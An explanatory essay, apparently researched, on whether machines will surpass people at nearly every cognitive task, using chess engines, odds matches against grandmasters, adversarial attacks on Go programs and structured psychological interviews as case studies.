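# Will machines surpass people at nearly every cognitive task? The argument from chess and psychological interviewing

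## What exactly is the claim?

The claim is that few cognitive tasks will remain at which people are clearly better than machines. A cognitive task is one whose result depends on thinking, perceiving or communicating rather than on bodily strength or dexterity, so drafting a contract counts but laying bricks does not. The argument starts from two examples. Computers already beat the best people at chess, and they may already beat experts at structured psychological interviews, in which the interviewer asks fixed questions and scores the answers by fixed rules.

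These steps differ a good deal in how certain they are. The chess step is an established fact. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs have improved since (Bostrom, 2014, *Superintelligence*). Only the size of their lead is still worth discussing, and chess players express it in Elo ratings, which measure playing strength.

The interview step is a conjecture about the present. Researchers could test it by having a machine and expert interviewers interview the same patients, then comparing both with a trustworthy diagnosis. Existing studies cover parts of that comparison. *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment*, a news item from Germany's Central Institute of Mental Health, reports that AI systems analysed interview transcripts about as reliably as young clinicians. But the claim is about matching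 experts, not young clinicians, and about conducting interviews as well as analysing them.

The last step is a prediction, and nothing measured today can confirm it. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an online essay, gives a version of the reasoning behind it. Measurable tasks at which people easily beat machines, such as recognising objects in a photograph or passing the bar exam, used to be easy to list and are getting harder to find. The prediction also assumes that this trend will carry over from tasks with clear scores to tasks that are hard to score, which results from chess and the bar exam can't establish. Someone could accept the chess result, reject the conjecture about interviews and still believe the prediction, or the other way round.

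### Chess engines and language models

The argument involves two kinds of machine, the first of which is the chess engine, a program that only plays or analyses chess. The University of Notre Dame's *Will computers ever become more intelligent than humans?* gives a simplified account of how one engine, Deep Blue, worked. On its turn, the program went through a range of possible moves, the opponent's possible replies to each, and so on. It scored the resulting positions and chose the move that led to the best one it could force. Stockfish, a leading engine today, combines this kind of search with a neural network that helps it judge positions. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values.

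A language model is also a neural network, but it takes in text (often images too) and answers in words, so it can attempt many different tasks. Its abilities come from training, the process that sets the adjustable values. In the main phase of training, a computer feeds the network stretches of text and has it assign a probability to each possible next word. The computer then shifts every value slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network continues text well, which requires it to have picked up a lot of grammar, facts and patterns of argument that nobody wrote in by hand. Bostrom gives an older, simpler example of the same principle, in which a neural network trained on sonar signals learned to tell submarines, mines and sea life apart more accurately than human experts, without anyone working out beforehand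 which features of the signal to use.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. In a game, the score can be whether the system wins. The backgammon program TD-Gammon reached championship level in 1992 by repeatedly playing against itself in this way. For a language model, the score may depend on whether code it writes runs correctly, or on which of two answers people prefer.

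### What "surpass" can mean

Suppose a company builds a program that translates contracts from Portuguese into English better than most people but worse than the best translators. Whether it has surpassed people at translation depends on four choices.

One has to choose which people to compare the machine with. The contract program easily beats the average adult, because most adults read no Portuguese. It might do better or worse than a trained legal translator, and it loses to the best translators in the world. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks) that compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso"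 the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The contract program would be Competent, or perhaps Expert. But it is unclear who counts as skilled. A bilingual waiter and a court translator both know Portuguese, and the program's percentile will depend on how many of each are in the sample. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, also finds that the percentiles need to be specified further.

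Other DeepMind researchers use quite different comparison groups. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The three-step claim also changes its comparison group, from the best players in chess to experts in interviewing to just "people" for everything else.

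The next choice is between average results and the worst case. Say the program's typical page is better than a professional's, but once in 3,000 pages it drops a "not" and reverses a clause about liability. A client who cannot risk one such page will still hire the professional. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, separates the two standards by defining a "weakly superhuman" system as better than all people most of the time and better than most people all of the time. A "strongly superhuman" system is better than everyone by a significant margin. Rare faults are also hard to find. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, warned that grotesque but infrequent errors can escape controlled testing and then emerge in use. He had the language model GPT-3 in mind, which is long out of date, but small samples can miss rare errors in better models too.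 A test of 200 pages would miss the fault in the contract program about 94 times out of 100.

The result also depends on time, money and tools. If a client needs a forty-page contract translated within a minute, the program beats every translator, because none of them could finish. If the best translators have a week, a legal dictionary and a colleague to check the draft, they win. If they may also use the program, the contest is no longer between people and machines. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving both sides the same instructions, response format and access to tools, and measuring speed separately. They would test an AI system together with its built-in tools, though they admit this is awkward, rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Genewein and colleagues point out that better tools also keep raising the human level. In the extreme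 case, people could match any machine by building it and then using it, so Genewein and colleagues limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010.

The claim must also specify whether one system has to do everything or whether each task may have its own machine. The contract program might be unable to do anything else. Davis observed that anyone who can translate well into French can presumably answer a question in French, while the translation programs of his day could not. Present language models can do both, but a chess engine such as Stockfish still cannot translate a contract. If separate machines are allowed, a large enough collection of narrow programs could make the claim true. If the claim requires a single general system, Stockfish is not even a partial example of it.

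Morris and colleagues therefore put narrow and general systems in separate columns of their table of levels. The table, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), lists Stockfish under "Superhuman Narrow AI" and puts Deep Blue, despite its victory over Kasparov, one level lower. Two columns may be too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposed five grades of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

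### Counting tasks

"Nearly every cognitive task" sounds like a percentage, perhaps 95% or 99%. The trouble is that tasks do not come ready divided.

The share of tasks on which machines lead depends on how the tasks are divided, even when the machines stay the same. Suppose machines lead on nine of ten tasks, including chess, and people lead on the tenth, negotiation. Machines then lead on 90% of the list. If negotiation is divided into eleven kinds, such as wage bargaining, divorce settlements and hostage talks, and people lead on all of them, machines lead on nine tasks out of twenty, or 45%. If negotiation is left whole and chess is divided into 91 openings instead, machines lead on 99 tasks out of 100.

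In general, the share of tasks on which machines lead is a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where s is 1 for a task on which machines lead and 0 otherwise, and the weights w add up to 1. Plain counting gives each entry on the list the weight 1/n, so whoever writes the list also sets the weights. The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a loose guide, avoids hand-written lists by averaging a system's performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. But this is still a choice of weights, and most computable tasks interest nobody. Genewein and colleagues mention that one could restrict the set to tasks "of current and future human interest", but someone would then have to decide which tasks those are.

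A figure such as "95% of cognitive tasks" means little until its author lists the tasks and says how much each one counts. The claim may not need a figure, though. We could instead ask people to name tasks they still do clearly better than machines, and see how numerous, varied and important their examples are.

### Ways of drawing the boundary

Definitions of general AI and superintelligence offer three main ways to settle which tasks count. One is by economic value. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some surveys of experts use a similar definition, a machine that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Using economic value helps because wages and prices supply weights for the tasks. But Morris and colleagues argue that some abilities, such as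 artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price. Read literally, the charter's definition also includes a lot of physical work, which the three-step claim leaves out.

Psychological tests of human mental abilities provide another boundary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It breaks these down into abilities such as induction, associative memory and spatial scanning, and gives a system a total score between 0% and 100%. Burnell and colleagues give a system a percentile on each of ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition.

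With a finite list like this, a percentage at least has a definite meaning, but it may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. Davis objects that the designers of human tests take for granted whatever all people share. A program of his time could pass a school science exam but fail to say whether a watermelon can be folded. Burnell and colleagues partly address this worry by asking for new, unpublished tasks in varied formats, including some that people find easy. They also say that existing tests have large gaps in their coverage of several faculties, including social cognition, which matters a great deal in an interview.

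Bostrom's definition of superintelligence draws the broadest boundary. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields, among which he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. His 2014 book, as quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, requires a superintelligence to think far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". This version compares it with humans rather than the best human brains, and doesn't specify whose interest defines the domains. Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom, cites another phrasing that compares it with "the best current human minds" in "many" domains instead of virtually all. He adds that Bostrom concedes the vagueness.

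The three-step claim resembles these definitions but is weaker in two respects. Bostrom requires machines to be ahead by a wide margin. The claim is only that people will rarely be clearly ahead, so a draw is enough. On some tasks no machine could do better than draw. Yudkowsky's example is tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player cannot beat a competent person. Bostrom also requires a single intellect. He excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many things, such as real-time conversation. A collection of separate programs would presumably fail his definition for the same reason, but it might still satisfy the claim by leaving few tasks at which people were clearly better.

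### What the claim leaves open

The claim doesn't require machines to be conscious. Bostrom leaves that open in his definition, as Morris and colleagues do in theirs of AGI. Morris and colleagues also agree with Alan Turing that what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it thinks. A machine doesn't have to work as a brain does, either. Deep Blue won at chess using a search that no human player could carry out. How a machine works matters for predicting whether success on one task will carry over to another, but it doesn't affect the score on the task itself.

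The claim is about what machines will be able to do, not which jobs they will take. Morris and colleagues separate what a system could do from what people use it for, because laws, ethical objections and social habits can keep a capable system out of use. A hospital might keep employing interviewers long after a machine had surpassed them if the law required a licensed clinician to sign the diagnosis. A publisher might replace its translators with a program that is worse than they are but far cheaper.

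## How far ahead of people are computers at chess?

Computers are so far ahead at chess that even the best people would hardly ever win or draw, so ordinary games no longer measure the gap well. Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, now get competitive games against engines mainly when the engine starts a piece short. Even then, the engine usually wins at fast time limits, though a strong grandmaster with an extra knight can probably still hold their own in slow games.

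### How an engine chooses a move

An engine such as Deep Blue searches a tree of moves and replies, with the current position at its root. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the engine stops after some number of moves and scores each position it has reached. A positive score favours White, and +1 means an advantage of roughly one pawn.

The minimax rule uses these scores to choose a move. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each.

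| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −3 | +6 | −3 |

White cannot force the +6 because Black chooses the reply, and White has to assume that Black will pick the lowest score available. A is therefore worth +1 and B is worth −3, so White plays A. In a deeper tree, the engine works back from the ends to the root in the same way, taking the highest value on White's turns and the lowest on Black's.

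Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the engine has scored A at +1, it turns to B and finds that the first reply leads to −3. B can now be worth −3 at most, whatever the second reply leads to, so the engine skips that reply. This avoids scoring only one position out of four, but the reduction grows quickly with depth. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, final positions. If the engine always looked at the best move first, it would need to score only 2 × 35² − 1 = 2,449 of them. No engine can always identify the best move in advance, but a good guess about the order achieves much of this reduction.

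The scores come from an evaluation function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the one in the 2016 version of Stockfish. It measured features of the position, such as the pieces on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, multiplied each by a tuned weight and added up the results. Such a sum is only reliable in quiet positions, where no capture would win material. If White's queen has just taken a pawn that Black defends, a plain count puts White a pawn ahead even though White is about to lose the queen. The engine therefore follows captures until it reaches a quiet position, and scores that one. Deep Blue had a very similar design.

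### Learning from self-play

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaZero without a handwritten evaluation. The only chess knowledge they gave it was the rules. AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at what to play, and a value between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game.

The network guides a different kind of search, Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero follows one line of play after another from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good values so far and that it has not yet tried often. When it stops, it ranks highest the moves that began the most lines.

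AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Training adjusted the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …)

Here z is the actual result of the game (+1, 0 or −1), each p is the network's probability for a move, and each π is the probability the search assigned to that move. (The full formula also has a penalty on large weights.) The first part pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those from the search. Since the search's probabilities are usually better, the network gradually learns to favour good moves that it previously needed a search to find, and the next search starts from better probabilities.

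After four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish. The fully trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish at one minute per move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its neural network must have been very good at selecting which positions to examine.

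Chess programmers objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's earlier match against Stockfish. Stockfish had only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions, and a fixed minute per move kept it from saving time for difficult moments. DeepMind answered in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under more normal time limits. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that all strong chess programs before AlphaZero relied on alpha-beta search with rules of thumb specific to chess. AlphaZero's method also worked for Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but each game needed its own training, and a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

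Stockfish's developers then borrowed half of the idea. In 2020 they kept the alpha-beta search but began to replace the handwritten evaluation with a small neural network. An ordinary computer can't run a large network on millions of positions a second. But a chess move changes only one or two pieces, so Stockfish can keep most of its previous calculation and update only the part the move affects. The new engine searches nearly as fast as before and judges positions much better.

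### Matches against people

A win in chess counts as one point and a draw as half. If one player's Elo rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With equal ratings, E is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Solving for d gives d = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)), the lead that a match result would imply. The table shows this lead for the best-known matches between computers and leading players, each of six games at slow tournament time limits.

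| Match | Circumstances | Computer's score | Implied lead of the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v. Garry Kasparov, Philadelphia, 1996 | Kasparov was world champion | 2–4 | −120 |
| Deep Blue v. Kasparov, New York, 1997 | IBM had upgraded the machine | 3½–2½ | +58 |
| Hydra v. Michael Adams, London, 2005 | Hydra ran on purpose-built hardware; Adams was in the world's top ten | 5½–½ | +417 |
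| Deep Fritz v. Vladimir Kramnik, Bonn, 2006 | Kramnik was world champion and had a copy of the program to practise against | 4–2 | +120 |

Six games are far too few to take the last column at face value. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 was especially narrow. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position where analysts later found a draw, and that extra half point would have levelled the match. Deep Fritz's margin over Kramnik was also partly luck, because Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move. But Deep Fritz ran on an ordinary desktop computer, whereas Deep Blue needed a specially built one. No reigning world champion since Kramnik has played a formal match against an engine on level terms.

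### Why the ratings can't simply be subtracted

The leading players in July 2026 had ratings in the 2700s. FIDE's *Alireza Firouzja wins Quantbox Chennai Grand Masters 2026* (2026), a report from the international chess federation, lists eight entrants rated between 2666 and 2766. One of them, Gukesh Dommaraju, won the world title in 2024 and was rated 2717. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. Volunteers who compile ratings from games between engines put the best versions of Stockfish at roughly 3600. That is 834 points above the top-rated entrant in Chennai, and by the formula, a person that far behind would score less than one point in a hundred games.

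That may well be about right, but the subtraction isn't valid. The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine on the list wouldn't change the predictions for games between engines. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Game Arena*, a report on a competition between language models, that results fix Elo ratings only up to a constant, and they set their weakest model at zero. Only games between engines and people could show how the two rating lists line up, and engines and grandmasters hardly ever play each other on level terms.

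Silver and colleagues note that the many draws in top-level chess also compress the rating scale. AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish without losing a game, and the formula converts this into a lead of just 100 rating points. A 100-point gap between two engines may therefore represent a different improvement from the same gap between two club players.

Playing more games without a handicap would not help much either. Against a computer rated 800 points higher, a grandmaster can expect to score about one point in a hundred games, and against one rated 1,000 points higher, about a third of a point. It would take hundreds of games to tell these two leads apart, and no grandmaster wants to play that many games and lose nearly all of them.

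### Games at odds

A handicap avoids this problem by making the scores closer. If an engine that starts without a knight scores 50% against a player, then its advantage over that player is worth about a knight.

The best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that produces Leela, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's principles. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs versions of it made for odds games on his home computers. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the result of an earlier match at knight odds against the grandmaster Awonder Liang. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes slow games against club players and masters, and collects blitz games against grandmasters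 in the world's top 50. Blitz gives each player only a few minutes for the whole game, plus a second or two per move.

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Liang | mixed | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| a knight | Nakamura | blitz | won 14–2 |
| a rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| a rook | top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
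| a rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

Between good players, being a rook down is normally hopeless. Yet top-50 grandmasters scored only about 25% in blitz games against the chess engine Leela when it started without a rook, and a player would have needed a rating of around 2900 to break even. Nakamura also drew a match against Leela in which it started without its queen and the games were even faster than blitz.

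In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat a version of Leela that gives up its queen for a knight, over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that international masters (the title just below grandmaster) and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14, and he had a losing score on his first day.

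The lead shrinks a lot when people have time to think. Liang lost six and drew four of his ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but he won one and drew three of his four slower games. Kaufman estimates from the Jerusalem games that in slow chess, a player rated about 2400 would break even with Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds. If he is right, a player rated 2750 with an extra knight should score about 70% against Leela. So the best human players are somewhat less than a knight behind in slow games, and much more than a rook behind in blitz.

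These are one man's estimates, and he tunes the programs himself. The Jerusalem figures also rest on 31 games at rook odds, in which Leela played at blitz speed on a single graphics card against up to twelve opponents at once, so a better-equipped Leela might do better. On the other hand, the odds versions are specialists at this kind of game, not just the strongest engine with a piece removed. They keep the position complicated until the opponent makes a mistake, which works against people but would work less well against another engine. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 92%.

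### Does a person still add anything?

For some years a person and an engine together were better than either alone. Kasparov promoted the idea in 1998 with a match in León where he and Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, and this time they drew 3–3. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters with strong computers took part, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. They were skilled at directing the engines, comparing their suggestions and deciding which positions needed more analysis.

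That advantage depended on engines having weaknesses that people could recognise, and better engines have fewer of them. Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, is the best place to see what remains of the advantage. Its international federation permits engines, and nearly every game in recent championship finals has ended in a draw. Silver and colleagues note that most experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play. If that is so, a person could improve on an engine's moves and still only draw.

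People still contribute before the game starts. Kaufman says his part in the odds project is to supply the hardware, update the openings, choose which network each bot uses and tune its settings. None of this involves choosing a move during play.

Research on other tasks fits this history. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone works, he said that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better, but that it was "statistically significantly worse". Combinations did better when people alone outperformed the AI, and they did better at creating content than at making decisions.

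Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, highlights an experiment on detecting fake reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, and accuracy fell when people, who were worse at the task, made the final decision. Somebody who judges reviews less well than the machine presumably can't tell which of its judgements to overrule. This applies even more strongly to a grandmaster overruling Stockfish. However, the 106 experiments in the analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they include few systems like today's language models, and their average result does not rule out human-AI teams doing well on particular tasks.

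### How well do language models play?

All the results so far come from programs built for chess. General language models are much weaker, though they now play better than most people.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had several language models play 32 games each against eight engines of varying strength. They converted the results to ratings on Lichess, a free chess website whose ratings run higher than FIDE's. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, while the median grandmaster on Lichess has a blitz rating of 2730. By the Elo formula, Gemini would score about 4.5 points in a hundred games against that grandmaster. But Lichess starts new players at 1500, and Gemini would beat somebody of that strength almost every time.

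Language models have improved quickly at chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes an early attempt with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which lost every game by repeatedly making illegal moves. The same paper cites an estimated rating of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, but that figure is on a different scale from Gemini's 2201, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't measure the improvement.

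Language models still attempt illegal moves. In the Game Arena competition, whose line-up dates from February 2026, a model receives the position and the list of moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it answers with an illegal move, it has three more attempts before it loses the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest player, needed fewer than 0.2 extra attempts per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five. Most illegal attempts came late in the game, often when a model was in check and proposed a move that left its king in check. The weaker models may have memorised the openings and lost track once the position was new. Competent chess engines never play illegal moves, because they use the rules to generate the moves they consider.

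A language model can play at a grandmaster's level with a chess engine's network attached. Bhaskar and colleagues did this with Queen, which joins a small language model to a network from Leela and reaches a rating of 2697. When they replaced Leela's network with a written description of the board at an early stage of training, the rating fell from 1782 to 514 and the model lost every game. Queen's strength thus depends heavily on Leela's network. The language model adds an explanation of each move, which engines do not provide. The explanations still contain mistakes. They averaged 2.76 out of 5 for correct use of chess concepts, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the judge.

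### Superhuman programs that lose to odd play

All these figures are averages over many games. A program with a superhuman average can still lose nearly every game to an opponent who has found a weakness in its play. The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo by playing only against that copy. The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple restriction on passing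 stopped this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the corrected version.

They then trained a new adversary against that corrected version. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and then to surround and capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, sometimes until the move before. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

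The adversary is weak at Go and loses to amateurs. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, studied its games and learned the trick. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo and amateurs beat the adversary, so any set of Elo ratings will give a badly wrong prediction for at least one pairing.

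KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo, using a slightly different version of the trick.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after another year of such training, along with two others. A new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The second defence was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, then won 81% of its games when that program examined fewer positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural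 network with a quite different type, and the resulting program also lost to attacks with rings.

The defences did stop the attacks they were trained on, and more search usually lowered the attackers' success rate. Wang and colleagues think that much more of this training might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. Both teams studied only Go, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so their results don't show that Stockfish has a similar weakness. But Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, which Leela also uses. A program that plays only itself may never encounter the strange positions that a different opponent would create. KataGo had played an enormous number of games without learning to protect a ring of stones, which beginners can do after a short explanation.

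## What is a structured psychological interview, and how did computers do at it before language models?

A structured psychological interview has fixed questions and scoring rules, so computers have been able to conduct simple ones since the 1960s. Patients often told a computer at least as much as they told a doctor, and formulas usually combined the answers as well as clinicians did, or better. But these programs could hardly interpret answers in patients' own words, so people still had to do most of the work that required understanding such answers.

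### From fixed questions to psychodynamic interviews

The Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI) gives the interviewer very little discretion. It consists mainly of yes/no questions and takes about a quarter of an hour. In the section on depression, the interviewer first asks whether the person has felt low, or has lost interest in most things, nearly every day for two weeks. If both answers are no, the interviewer goes on to the next disorder. Otherwise the interviewer asks about sleep, appetite, concentration and other symptoms, and counts the yeses. Five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, indicate a major depressive episode. *AutoPsyC* (Hossain, Ostermann et al., 2025) describes the MINI as an efficient way to screen people that sacrifices some diagnostic precision.

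The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 (SCID) covers diagnoses in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Clinicians often call it semi-structured, despite its name, because the interviewer can add questions and judges whether each diagnostic criterion is met instead of just recording the answers. Suppose a man says he hasn't lost interest in anything, but later mentions that he has quit his choir and stopped seeing friends. The interviewer can ask why, and may then mark loss of interest as present despite his first answer. Doing this well takes a lot of training, and an interview often lasts more than an hour.

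Psychodynamic interviews come from the psychoanalytic tradition. The interviewer looks for inner conflicts, defences (habitual ways of keeping painful feelings out of awareness) and patterns in relationships, which people often can't report directly. The psychoanalyst Otto Kernberg developed one of these interviews, the structural interview, around 1980. The interviewer starts with the patient's symptoms, then asks the patient to describe themselves and the important people in their life. If a woman calls her sister an angel and a few minutes later says her sister has ruined her life, the interviewer points out the contradiction and notes how she responds. The interviewer uses such moments to judge how stable her picture of herself and others is, which defences she relies on, and how well she can tell her own thoughts from outside reality. The interviewer then assigns her one of three levels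 of personality organisation: neurotic, borderline or psychotic.

Kernberg's interview has a plan but no fixed wording or scores. He and his colleagues later turned much of it into the Structured Interview of Personality Organization (STIPO). The 2007 version has 100 questions, and the interviewer scores the answers from 0 to 2. The interviewer still asks people to describe themselves, but uses a manual to score the description. A specific account with both strengths and faults gets a healthier score than a vague or contradictory one.

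Operationalized Psychodynamic Diagnosis (OPD), a German system, uses a semi-structured interview of about 90 minutes. Raters then assess the patient on five axes: the experience of illness, relationships, conflicts, personality structure and ordinary psychiatric diagnosis. The conflicts include dependency on others, dominance or submissiveness, self-sufficiency and self-esteem. Raters judge each conflict to be not present, of little significance, significant or very significant, unless they can't assess it. For example, if a nurse looks after her whole family, never accepts help and is furious that nobody offers any, a rater has to decide whether a buried wish to be cared for shapes her life or whether she is just overworked. Language models can now attempt these ratings.

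Open-ended psychoanalysis differs from all of these. The patient says whatever comes to mind, often several times a week for years. The analyst has no list of questions and gives no scores, and the purpose is to treat the patient, not to assess them. A program that conducted and scored OPD interviews perfectly might still be useless as an analyst.

### The four parts of an interviewer's work

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that she drinks "a bit at weekends". The interviewer draws out more information by asking about last Saturday, and learns that she drank two bottles of wine. The interviewer must then rate this information, for instance by deciding whether she regularly drinks more than she intends to, which is one criterion for alcohol use disorder.

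The interviewer then combines the ratings into a diagnosis or a formulation, an account of how a person's problems developed and what keeps them going. Perhaps she began drinking to get to sleep after her divorce, and now sleeps badly because she drinks. The interviewer also has to keep her trust throughout the conversation. If she feels judged, she may never mention the two bottles, and she may not come back.

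An interviewer can be good at one part and bad at another. A program might apply the diagnostic rules without mistakes but never find out about Saturday. The MINI makes the program's job easier by fixing the questions and the rule for the diagnosis, while OPD requires a lot of judgement in all four parts.

### When experts write the answer key

The rules of chess determine who won, but an interview study usually relies on an expert's judgement for the correct answer, which researchers call the reference standard. If a machine's diagnosis differs from the expert's, the study counts it as the machine's mistake, even when the expert was wrong. A machine could therefore score 100% only by copying the expert's errors. A study with one expert as the standard can show that a machine agrees with the expert, but not that it is better.

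Nobody can directly measure how often experts are wrong without a better standard, but researchers can measure how often they disagree. Suppose two clinicians separately assess the same 200 patients for depression. Each of them diagnoses 60 patients (30%), and they agree on 170 (85%). Some of this agreement would happen by chance. If each clinician picked 30% of the patients at random, both would say yes to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them and both would say no to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. They would agree on 58% without knowing anything about the patients. Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for this:

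κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance matters most for rare diagnoses. If each clinician diagnosed only 20 of the 200 patients and they still agreed on 170, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be only about 0.17.

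Real clinicians often do worse than 0.64. In the field trials for DSM-5, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patients in their usual way. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression. Agreement tends to be higher when the second clinician only scores a recording of the first one's interview. Lobbestael and colleagues (2011) tested the SCID this way and found an average kappa of about 0.7 for disorders such as depression and phobias. This method leaves out disagreement caused by interviewers asking different questions.

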